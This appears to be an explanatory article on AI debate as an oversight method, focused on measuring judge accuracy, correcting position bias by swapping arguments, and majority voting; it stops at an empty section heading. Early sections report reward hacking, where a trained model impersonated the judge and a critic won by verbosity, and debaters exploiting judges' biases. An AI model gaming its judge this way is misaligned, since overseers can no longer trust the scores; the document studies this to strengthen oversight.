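# Reducing position bias and improving judge accuracy in AI debate

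## What a debate judge does and how its accuracy is measured

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor could not reliably answer alone. Two debaters, usually copies of one language model, argue for opposing answers. A judge, either a person or a model, reads the transcript and picks one of the answers. The debaters normally have knowledge or skill that the judge lacks. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of giving good feedback on AI work that people cannot check unaided, such as a long report on public policy.

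*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a game. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human then decides which gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

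Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, and the judge leans toward Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent resigns because it sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind. The judge only has to settle the last disputed point, which is a much smaller task than comparing every destination in the world. But the judge can feel sure at any stage and still be wrong. Irving and colleagues treated whether their claim holds in a given setting as an empirical question.

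### Why errors by the judge matter

Irving and colleagues designed debate for training AI models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, receives a score for each, and shifts toward those that scored well. If the score is a judge's verdict, the model can raise its score by learning to exploit any mistake the judge makes regularly. This is usually called reward hacking, where the score goes up while the work gets worse.

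In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the scores.) They used the answer key only to measure correctness. The reward rose while the share of correct solutions fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions contained commentary that impersonated the judge or another participant. Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, trained to argue against each solution. With the critic, the judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked about two percentage points higher and held there. However, the critic could also exploit the judge's weaknesses, and in early runs without a word limit it won almost every time by writing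 at length.

Some judging errors are also more harmful than others. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that a judge who approves a wrong solution teaches the model that flawed reasoning is rewarded, while a judge who rejects a right one only withholds a reward. When a critic helped in their experiments, it was mostly by reducing approvals of wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Accuracy counts both errors equally, so two judges with the same accuracy may not be equally safe to train on.

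Human judges have exploitable habits too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) built debates about detective stories in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known weakness in human judgment, for example by adding jargon, padding or logical fallacies. Across 369 participants, verdicts shifted by an average of 8.6 percentage points toward the rewritten side, whichever suspect it accused. An arbitrary rewrite would probably have a smaller effect, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had already moved at least one model judge. However, training debaters would similarly select for arguments that move the judge.

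### One debate from question to verdict

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) includes a debate that shows each step of the procedure. The question was who Teena is and what role she plays in the first two chapters of a science-fiction story that both debaters could read but the judge could not. Both answers described her as the friend and neighbor of a boy named Eddie. In answer A, which was correct, she joins him on a prospecting hike where they find no trace of radioactivity but enjoy a lunch. In answer B, she joins him on a hike during which he teaches her all about isotopes.

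In the first round, debater A quoted lines about searching for uranium and about eating sandwiches before going home. Debater B quoted a long passage in which Eddie explains how scientists make elements radioactive. Either case alone would have looked sound to someone who had not read the story.

In the second round, debater A objected to the timing of the isotope passage without disputing the passage itself. Eddie gives the explanation at dinner, after the hike, and debater A quoted the question from Teena's mother that prompts it. Debater B, who was writing at the same time and could not see this objection, quoted more of Eddie's explanation. In the third round, debater A repeated the objection, and debater B nearly conceded it by replying that Teena's role as a learner "extends beyond a single dinner conversation".

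The human judge read all three rounds, wrote that the talk about isotopes seemed to have taken place at dinner, and assigned 85% confidence to answer A. The judge could do this without knowing the story, because it only required noticing that one debater had raised a specific objection and the other had failed to answer it.

In this simultaneous debate, both sides wrote each round without seeing the other's text for that round. In a sequential debate, the second speaker sees the first speaker's text before replying.

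### The test setting of Khan and colleagues

Much of the evidence on improving judges comes from the setting that produced this example, or from similar ones. Its central feature is that the debaters can read a source text that the judge cannot. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had used the same design earlier, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, with human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. Their human judges reached 84% accuracy. When they used GPT-4 as the debaters instead, debate showed no advantage over the alternative they compared it with. Khan and colleagues set out to get a positive result with models as debaters.

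Khan and colleagues ran their experiments between November 2023 and January 2024, so the results describe models that are now several generations old. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and were about science-fiction stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They kept only questions that were hard but had a clear answer. Every annotator with unlimited time had chosen the correct answer, and fewer than half of those with 45 seconds had done so. The debates used two of each question's four options, the correct answer and the "best distractor", the wrong option that annotators had rated most tempting.

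Each debate ran for three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument and 900 per transcript. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. For the main results, the debater was GPT-4-Turbo, and a selection step kept the most persuasive of 16 candidate arguments in each round. The model judges were GPT-4-Turbo and three weaker models: Claude 2.1, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Mixtral 8x7B.

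For the human trials, Khan and colleagues recruited 30 paid workers and, after a trial period, kept the 21 who best agreed with one another and explained their decisions. Selecting on accuracy would have required an answer key, which a real overseer would lack. The final test collected 953 judgments on 47 questions. Judges gave each verdict as a confidence between 5% and 95%, such as the 85% for Teena.

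The information gap is a convenient but imperfect stand-in for a gap in ability. It forces the judge to rely on the debaters, and it lets researchers use the best available model as judge. Khan and colleagues found that without the information gap, their model judges gained nothing from debate on most tasks, possibly because a judge that can work out the answer directly has little use for the transcript. But some of the benefit may come simply from debaters quoting the right passage, and quotations would not close the gap with a future system, which might reason better than its overseer.

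### What the judge's accuracy is compared with

Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer. With two options, random guessing gives an expected accuracy of 50%, but an accuracy of 76% is hard to interpret without knowing how the same judge scores under other conditions. Khan and colleagues reported the following figures, with GPT-4-Turbo as the model judge.

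| Condition | What the judge receives | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive judge | The question and the two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | One model's case for one assigned answer | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | Two models' cases for opposing answers | 76% | 88% |
| Expert judge | The question, the answers and the full story | 92.5% | At least 89% (estimate) |

Comparison with a **naive judge** shows what the arguments add. A judge may already know the answer, guess it from the wording, or, if it is a model, have seen the story in its training data. The naive model judge scored 48%, no better than chance, so these explanations are unlikely in its case. The human figure of 60% is less reliable because Khan and colleagues measured it on a separate set of 24 questions. The 28-point gain for human judges may therefore partly reflect a difference in difficulty between the two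 sets.

Another way to get a baseline is to ask the same judges before and after the debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) did this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They used little-known scientific and technological topics, and arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a false belief about the topic. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a gain of 16 points that the final accuracy alone would not show. Results for weaker model judges were mixed, and some lost accuracy.

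**Expert judge.** An expert judge sees the source text, so comparing against one measures how much accuracy is lost by hiding the text and gives a realistic upper limit. GPT-4-Turbo answered 7.5% of the questions wrongly even when it could read the story, and better debating could not be expected to remove those errors. Khan and colleagues did not test human expert judges. They took the 89% figure for humans from the dataset's annotators, and considered it a lower bound because their questions had passed a stricter filter.

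In **consultancy**, one model argues for an assigned answer, which is correct half the time, and the judge may question the model. Comparing consultancy with debate isolates the value of having an opponent. Khan and colleagues allowed the consultant 300 words per argument so that judges read a similar amount of text in consultancy and debate. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a worst-case version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common training method in which people rate a model's outputs. In both, a person who cannot check the facts must evaluate a single source that may be misleading them.

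Debate beat consultancy by 22 points with the model judge and by 10 points with human judges. The 10-point lead is the better evidence, because much of the 22-point lead may reflect the model judge's tendency to accept the consultant's answer. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael noted that this judge did so about 90% of the time. A judge that does this regardless of the truth is right in 90% of the cases where the consultant is right and in 10% of the cases where the consultant is wrong, which averages to 50% however good the arguments are. Assigning answers also handicaps the consultant by making it defend positions it might never have taken. Elasky and colleagues avoided this by letting the model argue for its own solution.

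### Performance gap recovered

Accuracies from different tests are hard to compare, because the naive and expert figures differ from one test to the next. Performance gap recovered (PGR) expresses a protocol's accuracy as a position between the two:

PGR = (protocol accuracy − naive accuracy) / (expert accuracy − naive accuracy)

A value of 0 means that the arguments did not improve the judge's accuracy, and a value of 1 means that the judge did as well as if it had read the story. For debate with the model judge, the value is (75.6 − 48) / (92.5 − 48) = 27.6 / 44.5, or about 62%. Khan and colleagues reported about 60% on a larger set of 400 questions. For consultancy, the figures in the table give (54 − 48) / 44.5, or about 13%.

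The ratio's reliability depends on both of its reference points. For human judges, an expert accuracy of 89% gives (88 − 60) / (89 − 60), or about 97%, which suggests that debate nearly made up for not having read the story. But 89% is a lower bound on expert accuracy. If people with the story would have answered every question correctly, the same data give 28 / 40, or 70%. The ratio could therefore lie anywhere between about 70% and 97%, and the use of a separate set of questions for naive judges adds further uncertainty.

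The percentage of a gap recovered also doesn't show how large the gap was. Kenton and colleagues used different reference points and reported that debate training recovered 45% of the performance gap between training on the judge's verdicts without a critic and training on the answer key. That gap was only 4.7 percentage points, so recovering 45% of it was a gain of 2.1 points, compared with 27.6 points for the 62% recovered in the reading-comprehension test.

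### Persuasiveness and Elo ratings

Accuracy and PGR both require an answer key, which an overseer facing an open question doesn't have. Researchers therefore also measure persuasiveness, which requires only the judge's verdicts. Persuasiveness is how often a debater wins when it argues both sides of each question. The debater argues both sides because some answers are easier to defend, and a debater assigned more of those would look stronger than it is.

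To compare many debaters, Khan and colleagues converted their win rates into Elo ratings, a system first developed for chess. If two debaters have ratings E1 and E2, the predicted win rate of the first is:

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((E2 − E1) / 400))

Two debaters with equal ratings should each win 50% of their debates against each other. The strongest debater in the human trials, GPT-4-Turbo with the selection step, had a rating of 141 on a scale that set plain Claude 2.1 at zero. A lead of 141 points gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.3525)), so it should win about 69% of its debates against Claude. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and they apply only to the judges whose decisions produced them. Two weaker debaters were 139 points apart with model judges, yet human judges reached very similar accuracy when each debater argued against a copy of itself.

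A debater has learned, or been selected, to win from either side, so a persuasive debater is not necessarily truthful. Accuracy is measured in a different kind of match, in which two copies of the same debater face each other and the judge must pick the correct side. Khan and colleagues found that judges in debate were more accurate when both debaters were more persuasive, whereas in consultancy, more persuasive models made judges less accurate. If the debate result held generally, developers could improve debaters by rewarding wins alone, without an answer key.

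### What a method can change

A rise in reported accuracy can mean different things, depending on what a method for improving debate changes. Some methods change the judge's verdict on a fixed transcript, for example by asking the judge several times and taking the majority answer. Others change the arguments the judge reads, by having the debater write several drafts or by adding a critic. Others change only the researcher's estimate of the judge's accuracy, without affecting the arguments or verdicts.

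Measured judge accuracy needs separate attention because concessions can inflate it. A debater concedes when it admits, against instructions, that its assigned answer is wrong. Khan and colleagues found that models assigned the wrong answer often conceded. If they always conceded, judge accuracy would reach 100%, but the method would still be useless on questions whose answers the debaters did not know. Reducing concessions can therefore lower measured accuracy while making it a better guide to how debate would perform in use.

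Position bias is the effect that the position of an argument or answer has on a verdict, regardless of content. It can distort both individual verdicts and the accuracy estimate. Khan and colleagues found it in their model judges, most strongly in GPT-3.5-Turbo.

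## Swapping the arguments and combining the two verdicts

In a swap, the judge sees the same debate again with the two sides' positions exchanged. The arguments are identical, so a judge that responded only to content would pick the same answer twice. If it picks a different answer, at least one of its verdicts depended on something else, usually the order, but the disagreement doesn't show which verdict is correct. Researchers combine the two verdicts in several ways, which can produce very different accuracy figures for the same judge.

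### The procedure

Khan and colleagues designed their simultaneous debates so that they could swap a finished transcript. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write debater prompts that contain no letters, names or positions. Each debater learns which answer to defend and which to oppose, but not whether the judge will see its answer as A or B. It also reads the transcript with its own arguments first, whichever side it is on.
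2. Generate the debate once.
3. Build two transcripts. In the original, answer 1 has the label A and the argument for answer 1 opens every round. In the swapped version, answer 2 has the label A and the argument for answer 2 opens every round.
4. Give each transcript to the judge separately, with a prompt explaining that Debater A argues for answer A and Debater B for answer B.
5. Translate each verdict from a letter back into an answer.

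In the debate about Teena, the correct answer (the hike with the lunch) was answer A. If the answers were swapped, it would become answer B, and the debater quoting Eddie's explanation of isotopes would speak first in all three rounds. A consistent judge would choose A the first time and B the second.

The first step matters because a debater that knows its label may use it in an argument, and a sentence such as "Debater B never mentions the lunch" would refer to the wrong debater after a swap. Khan and colleagues point out that human names add another problem, since a debater who calls its opponent Bob may also write "his argument", and a program would have to find and change every pronoun.

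The last step is easy to get wrong. Without the translation, a perfectly consistent judge would appear to reverse its verdict in every debate, and a judge that always picked A would appear perfectly consistent.

A swap changes the label, the debater's name and the order of the text together, so it measures their combined effect. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) separated names from positions by renaming the two assistants whose answers a model judge was comparing. With the standard names, Claude-v1 favored whichever answer came first on 75.0% of pairs. With new names, the figure was 11.2%, so much of its apparent position bias was a preference for the name "Assistant A". Renaming barely affected GPT-4, which went from 30.0% to 28.7%. The distinction matters when rewriting the judge's prompt, but less when swapping the arguments,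 because a swap exchanges both names and positions.

The second verdict takes little compute compared with the debate. In the main experiments of Khan and colleagues, each debate had six arguments with 16 candidates for each, so one debate required at least 96 candidate arguments. Swapping the arguments adds only one call to the judge. The same judge can give both verdicts only if it is a model, because a person who has already read the debate cannot judge it afresh.

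### Debates that have to run twice

Swapping the arguments in a finished debate does not work for every format. In an interactive debate, the judge asks questions between rounds, and human judges often address a debater by name or letter. The questions also depend on what the judge has read and in what order, so a judge who had read the other side first might have asked different questions and received different replies.

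Swapping the two speakers in a sequential debate would put a reply before the argument it answers. In a simultaneous debate, a reply always answers an argument from an earlier round, so it comes after that argument in either order.

For both formats, the researcher has to generate a new debate with the sides' positions swapped, as Khan and colleagues did in their human trials. This requires a second debate as well as a second verdict. It also makes the comparison less exact because the arguments differ, so a changed verdict could be due to the new positions or to a better argument in the new debate. In a sequential debate, swapping the speakers also changes who speaks last.

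Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared simultaneous and sequential debates in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a Google DeepMind paper that predates the one on reward hacking. They found no significant difference in judge accuracy, which suggests that having the last word mattered little for those models. In the prompts, they named the debaters Alice and Bob and told each the other's name. They generated new debates for the reverse order.

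### Combining the two verdicts

Suppose a judge reads 100 debates in both orders. It picks the correct answer both times in 60 of them and the wrong answer both times in 10. In the other 30, its answer changes after the swap, and because each debate has only two answers, exactly one of the two verdicts is right.

| Rule | What happens in the 30 debates | Result over 100 debates |
|---|---|---|
| Average the accuracy | Each counts as half right | 75% |
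| Call disagreement a tie | Neither side wins | 60 right, 10 wrong, 30 ties |
| Abstain | The judge gives no answer | 60 right of 70 answered (86%) |
| Break ties at random | A coin picks the answer | 75% on average |
| Average the log-odds | The more confident verdict stands | Between 60% and 90% |

Averaging the accuracy means scoring all 200 verdicts, of which 60 + 60 + 30 = 150 are right. This is the natural rule for a researcher who has an answer key. It measures the judge's overall accuracy but doesn't decide any particular debate.

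The tie rule comes from Zheng and colleagues, who declared a winner only if the judge preferred the same answer in both orders. They were comparing chatbots on open-ended requests, where two answers can be equally good and a tie may be the right verdict. In a debate with one correct answer, a tie is never right, and the judge's measured accuracy depends on how the researcher scores ties. Accuracy is 75% if ties get half credit and 60% if they get none.

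*AMULET* (Ramnath, Mudgil and colleagues, 2025) used the no-credit version to test judges on long conversations with two possible final replies. A judge scored a point only if it chose the better reply in both orders. On one set of conversations, a standard GPT-4o judge scored 55.7%. Under this rule, a judge that tossed a coin for each verdict would score 25%, rather than the usual 50%, and one that always picked A would score zero.

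Abstaining produces the highest figure in the example, 86%, only because the judge no longer answers the 30 debates on which its verdict depended on the order. Its accuracy on those 30 is 50% by construction, so passing them to a second judge would help if that judge did better than chance on them. A second judge that was right on 70% of them would bring the total to 60 + 21 = 81 correct answers. The second judge may be less accurate on these debates than it usually is, because debates that produce unstable verdicts are probably harder than average. Abstaining also doesn't correct the 10 errors that the judge made in both orders.

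Breaking ties at random gives an answer for every debate. A random pick is right in about 15 of the 30 ties, which brings the expected number of correct answers back to 75. Doing better than 75% on all 100 debates requires some information about which of the two conflicting verdicts is right.

### What averaging log-odds does

A model judge's probabilities are one possible source of that information. Besides picking a letter, the judge assigns a probability to A and to B, and it may be nearly certain in one order and much less certain in the other. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it.

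Log-odds are convenient because separate influences on a verdict can be modeled as adding up. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, and Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, both model judges in this way. Let e be the contribution of the evidence in favor of answer 1, and let b be the contribution of being in position A. In the original transcript, answer 1 is in position A, so the judge's log-odds for A are:

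first reading = b + e

After the swap, answer 2 is in position A and the same evidence counts against A:

second reading = b − e

Half the difference between the readings is ((b + e) − (b − e)) / 2 = e, so the position effect cancels. Half their sum is b, which measures the position bias. The rule's name comes from writing both readings as log-odds for answer 1, which makes them e + b and e − b, with an average of e. With only one order, the judge's reading is a single sum, so we can't tell a strong argument from a favorable position.

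By the same equations, if e is larger than b in magnitude, the two readings have opposite signs, so the judge picks A once and B once, which is the same answer both times. If b is larger, both readings have the sign of b, so the judge picks the same letter twice and its answer changes.

For example, suppose the judge gives A a 95% probability originally and 60% after the swap. The log-odds are 2.94 and 0.41. Half the difference is 1.27, which corresponds to a 78% probability for answer 1. Half the sum is 1.67, so position had more influence than evidence, and the judge picked A both times. The rule favors answer 1 because the judge was more confident when it chose that answer.

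With two readings, averaging log-odds always has this effect. Averaging plain probabilities would pick the same winner with a different level of confidence. In the example, answer 1 had 95% and then 40%, an average of 67.5%. Cai and colleagues show that the difference matters when ranking many responses. If a judge has a position bias, averaged probabilities generally do not fit a model that gives each response one score, but the separated evidence term does.

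The gain over a coin toss therefore depends on whether the judge's more confident verdict is usually right, and there is reason to doubt that it is. Khan and colleagues extracted probabilities from GPT-4-Turbo and expected them to be near 50% whenever a swap changed the verdict. Average confidence was lower in those debates, but in 25% of cases the model remained more than 98% confident while reversing its decision. At such extremes, tiny differences have large effects. If the judge gives A 99.9% in one order and 98.5% in the other, the formula assigns an 80% probability to the answer with the higher figure, based on a gap of 1.4 percentage points.

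Some judges provide only labels, without probabilities. Zhang and colleagues had only labels in their experiments, so their method accumulates evidence over many swapped pairs. That can reveal a judge's general bias, but when the two labels for a single pair conflict, there is no way to tell from them which one to prefer.

### When the bias depends on the content

The bias cancels only if b is the same in both orders. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume this, giving each judge one constant bias. The assumption can fail in a debate, where an argument that opens with a vivid quotation might benefit more from coming first than a dry one would.

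Let the position effect be b₁ when answer 1 comes first and b₂ when answer 2 does. The readings are then b₁ + e and b₂ − e, and half their difference is:

e + (b₁ − b₂) / 2

Suppose answer 1 is correct and the evidence favors it slightly, with e = 0.5. Position adds 0.4 when answer 1 comes first and 2.0 when answer 2 does. The readings are 0.9 and 1.5, and half their difference is −0.3, so the rule picks the wrong answer. The judge's output would not reveal the error, because two readings cannot determine three unknowns (e and the two position effects).

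Cai and colleagues also treat the effect of order as constant for each judge, although they cite earlier findings that it varies with the task and the difficulty of the comparison. Their data, more than 410,000 judgments by 21 model judges in both orders, could help test how much this variation matters for pairs of chatbot answers.

Even when b is constant, swapping leaves other biases in place, because e includes everything that moves with the argument. A judge that favors long arguments, for example, will favor them in either position. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that varying the order within a pair identifies the position effect but cannot separate a judge's bias toward features of the items from the items' quality. Any correction for that bias depends on the researcher's prior assumptions.

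### The test of both orders by Kenton and colleagues

Khan and colleagues recommended judging every debate in both orders. In a 2024 paper, Kenton and colleagues checked whether this was worth doubling the number of judgments. They used nine tasks and four judge models, the strongest being Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Using both orders did not significantly change mean accuracy, but it slightly reduced the variance. Kenton and colleagues also recorded the average position of the chosen answer, counting the first as 1 and the second as 2, so 1.5 meant no lean. Judges often leaned toward one position, more so in debate than in the other protocols. The average position was the same with one order as with both. The researchers concluded that randomizing answer positions was sufficient.

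These results are expected on a balanced dataset, even with a strongly biased judge. If the correct answer comes first half the time, showing each debate in one random order is like picking one of its two possible verdicts at random. In the 100-debate example, the judge gets the 60 stable debates right and, on average, half of the 30 unstable ones, for an accuracy of 75%. Judging both orders and averaging also gives 75%. Swapping doesn't change the judge, so its average lean toward one position stays the same.

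In Khan and colleagues' single-order setting, the correct answer always came first, according to Kenton and colleagues, who learned this from them privately. If the judge in the example picked A twice in all 30 unstable debates, it would score 90% in that setting, and adding the swapped versions would lower its score to 75%. A judge that leaned toward B would have a single-order score of 60%. Swapping was therefore essential for an unbiased estimate in Khan and colleagues' setting but nearly redundant in Kenton and colleagues', so the two papers conflict less than their recommendations suggest.

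Judging each debate in both orders also lowers the variance of the measured accuracy. With one random order per debate, an accuracy of 75% measured on 100 debates has a standard error of 4.3 percentage points. Using both orders reduces it to 3.4 points, because chance no longer decides the 30 debates whose verdict changes with the order. Achieving the same reduction with single verdicts would take about 67 more debates, which would usually cost much more to generate than the 100 additional verdicts.

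Two verdicts on the same question tend to agree, so treating the 200 verdicts as independent would give a standard error of 3.1 points, which is too small. Kenton and colleagues averaged each pair before calculating their error bars. They also generated new debates for the reverse order, so part of their reduction in variance may come from averaging over two sets of arguments as well as two positions.

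An unbiased estimate of accuracy is enough for comparing protocols or debaters, but it does not help someone who has to act on a particular debate. If each debate is judged in one random order, that order determines 30 of the 100 verdicts in the example, and the overseer cannot tell which 30. Judging both orders identifies them, so the overseer can abstain, ask another judge or look at the probabilities. Kenton and colleagues compared average accuracies and did not test these uses.

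### Randomizing when only one verdict is affordable

Some budgets allow only one verdict per debate, and a human judge can normally give only one. The minimum precaution is then to randomize the order for each debate. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) includes a program that does this for pairs of responses. It places either response first with equal probability, records the order, and converts the judge's choice back to the original response. Zheng and colleagues considered random assignment effective at a large scale.

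The number of debates matters because coin flips can produce an uneven split. If the correct answer came first in 60 of the 100 debates, the judge that always picks A in unstable debates would have an expected accuracy of 60 + 0.6 × 30 = 78%, three points too high. In a test with an answer key, the researcher can avoid an uneven split by placing the correct answer first in exactly half the debates and shuffling them.

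Another option is to judge a small random subset of debates in both orders. This gives an estimate of the consistency rate, the share of debates on which the judge picks the same answer before and after a swap. Single verdicts cannot provide that estimate. Repeating a verdict in the same order cannot replace swapping. In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a video-editing benchmark, model judges gave highly consistent verdicts when they saw the same order again, despite a large position effect.

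Swapping only a subset of comparisons may also be enough to correct for position bias. Cai and colleagues tested their method on pairs of chatbot answers, using five order-sensitive judges and only 5% of comparisons in the reverse order. Rankings that ignored order became markedly worse, while rankings from the model with a separate position term remained stable. This correction relies even more than a full swap on the bias being constant, since most items appear in only one order.

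With more than two options, a single swap cannot put every option in every position equally often. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studies judges that choose a score from a list, and arranges the lists so that every score appears equally often in every position. A debate among four answers could similarly use four rotations of the list instead of all 24 possible orders.

### How swapping compares with other remedies

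*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) directly compared swapping with changes to the judge's prompt. Five judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B) compared pairs of answers, not debates. The swap used the tie rule. One prompt change was a rubric, which had the judge score each answer against five criteria, and another was chain-of-thought, which required step-by-step analysis before the verdict. A combined method used all three.

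The figures below are percentage-point changes in agreement with the reference labels, given as a range from the worst to the best result among the five judges. MT-Bench consists of open-ended requests, with human preferences as labels. LLMBar consists of pairs of answers in which one is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing.

| Remedy | Calls per verdict | MT-Bench | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|
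| Swap with ties | 2 | +0.7 to +4.7 | −11.1 to −1.5 |
| Rubric | 1 | −1.0 to +2.2 | −8.0 to +2.0 |
| Chain-of-thought | 1 | +0.2 to +7.2 | 0 to +13.0 |
| All three combined | 2 | −0.5 to +11.5 | −13.0 to +4.0 |

Swapping slightly improved every judge's score on MT-Bench, but only Gemini 2.5 Flash's 4.7-point gain was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. On LLMBar, swapping lowered every judge's score, largely because of the scoring. Every LLMBar pair has a better answer, so a tie always counts as an error, and the judge gets credit only if it is right in both orders. Apart from random variation between runs, a judge cannot be right in both orders more often than it is right in one.

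Debates with one correct answer resemble LLMBar in this respect. The losses are therefore a reason not to use the tie rule in debate, but they don't show whether swapping the arguments would help with a different combining rule. The gains on MT-Bench probably don't carry over to these debates, because human raters on MT-Bench sometimes called a tie and a judge could earn credit by doing the same.

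The combined method was best on MT-Bench for three of the five judges. Its better prompt made Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts agree more often across the two orders, which reduced ties from 32.8% of pairs with the swap alone to 12.5%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combined method cost about $0.001 per verdict and reached 71.0% agreement, the highest in the study.

Soumik's results also show that swapping can leave other biases in place. When two answers had the same content, four of the five judges strongly preferred the one with headings and lists to the one in plain prose. Swapping had almost no effect on that preference, whereas chain-of-thought reduced it somewhat.

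Evidence from debates counts against chain-of-thought, even though it looks like the best single remedy in the table. When Kenton and colleagues asked judges in 2024 to reason before giving a verdict, accuracy tended to fall or showed no significant change. They suggested that a weak judge's own reasoning may lead it to disregard better reasoning in the transcript. The effect on position bias is also uncertain. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that, on pairs of answers, removing chain-of-thought reduced the most extreme cases of position bias, though not always the average.

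Adding worked examples to the judge's prompt has also produced clearer gains on chatbot comparisons than on debates. Zheng and colleagues found that three examples raised GPT-4's consistency rate on pairs of similar chatbot answers from 65.0% to 77.5%, but made each call four times as expensive. They cautioned that higher consistency may not mean higher accuracy. On debates, Kenton and colleagues gave judges up to six examples, balancing the position of the correct answer across them, and saw no significant improvement in accuracy.

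## Taking several verdicts and training the judge

A model judge can give different verdicts on the same transcript, even when it reads it in the same order, because language models usually choose each word partly at random. Combining several verdicts reduces this randomness, but it leaves the mistakes that the judge makes on nearly every run. Correcting those requires using a different judge, training the judge better, or setting some verdicts aside.

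### Repeated votes from one judge

In majority voting, the judge reads the same transcript several times and the answer with the most votes wins. An odd number of votes avoids ties. Khan and colleagues tried this with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge on 400 questions. Three votes raised its accuracy in debate by about 4 percentage points, cutting its errors by 19%. More votes did not improve accuracy further.

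The votes have to be able to differ, which depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. At zero, the model always picks the most likely next token, so three votes would be nearly identical. Khan and colleagues tried several temperatures and got stable results at 0.8, with a prompt instructing the judge to reason step by step before giving its verdict.

Majority voting is more informative when the judge reasons before each verdict, because each run may focus on a different argument and the majority verdict is the one most lines of reasoning reach. If the judge outputs only a letter and has a 70% probability of choosing A on a given transcript, the majority of many samples will be A, which one call at temperature zero would have returned anyway.

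It is less clear whether reasoning helps a single verdict. The 2024 Google DeepMind experiments found no benefit on debates. In their 2026 training experiments, Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than fifty words, and the judge became much easier to exploit. The experiment didn't separate the two changes, and the task was mathematics, where working through the steps is an obvious way to check a solution.

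In consultancy, voting lowered accuracy by up to half a point. A likely reason is that the judge accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time, and voting strengthens any tendency the judge already has. Suppose the judge accepts 94% of correct answers and 86% of wrong ones, which gives an accuracy of (94 + 14) / 2 = 54%. With three votes, it accepts 99% of correct answers and 95% of wrong ones, and accuracy falls to 52%.

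### Why more votes add so little

A gain of 4 points that removes 19% of errors implies an error rate of about 21% before voting, or 79% accuracy. (The 76% in the main results came from a smaller set of questions.) If every vote had an independent 79% chance of being right, the chance that at least two of three were right would be:

0.79³ + 3 × 0.79² × 0.21 = 0.886

So three votes should have reached about 89%, and five votes 93%. The judge reached about 83%.

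The calculation fails because debates differ in difficulty. For each debate, the judge has some probability q of picking the correct answer on a single run. Taking the majority of three runs raises a q of 90% to 97% but lowers a q of 30% to 22%. Voting therefore helps on debates where the judge is usually right and hurts on those where it is usually wrong. A judge that is always right on 79 debates and always wrong on 21 stays at 79% accuracy with any number of votes.

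Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured this effect in an audit of model judges. They describe it by the correlation ρ between errors on repeated votes. If ρ is 0, q is the same for every question. If ρ is 1, the judge is always right or always wrong on each question. Between these extremes, they assume that q follows a beta distribution with parameters ps and (1 − p)s, where p is the accuracy of a single vote and s = 1/ρ − 1. Applying their formula to a judge with 79% accuracy gives:

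| Error correlation ρ | Three votes | Five votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 93.4% |
| 0.3 | 82.6% | 84.0% |
| 0.7 | 79.5% | 79.7% |
| 0.95 | 79.0% | 79.0% |

Khan and colleagues' result fits a correlation of roughly 0.3. At that level, going from three votes to five should still raise accuracy by about a percentage point, which a test on 400 questions could easily miss.

Yang and colleagues found much higher correlations when models compared pairs of chatbot answers. They sampled each judge repeatedly at a temperature of 0.7. On LLMBar, the benchmark with superficially appealing wrong answers, the correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen3 models and between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model scored 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

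The audit also supports the formula. Predictions that assumed independent votes missed the observed accuracy by a median of 7.8 points on LLMBar and 9.3 points on a second set of comparisons. The corrected predictions had a median error below 1 point and a maximum error below 2. A researcher can therefore estimate ρ from a small sample with known answers and use it to decide whether to collect more votes.

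### Panels of different models

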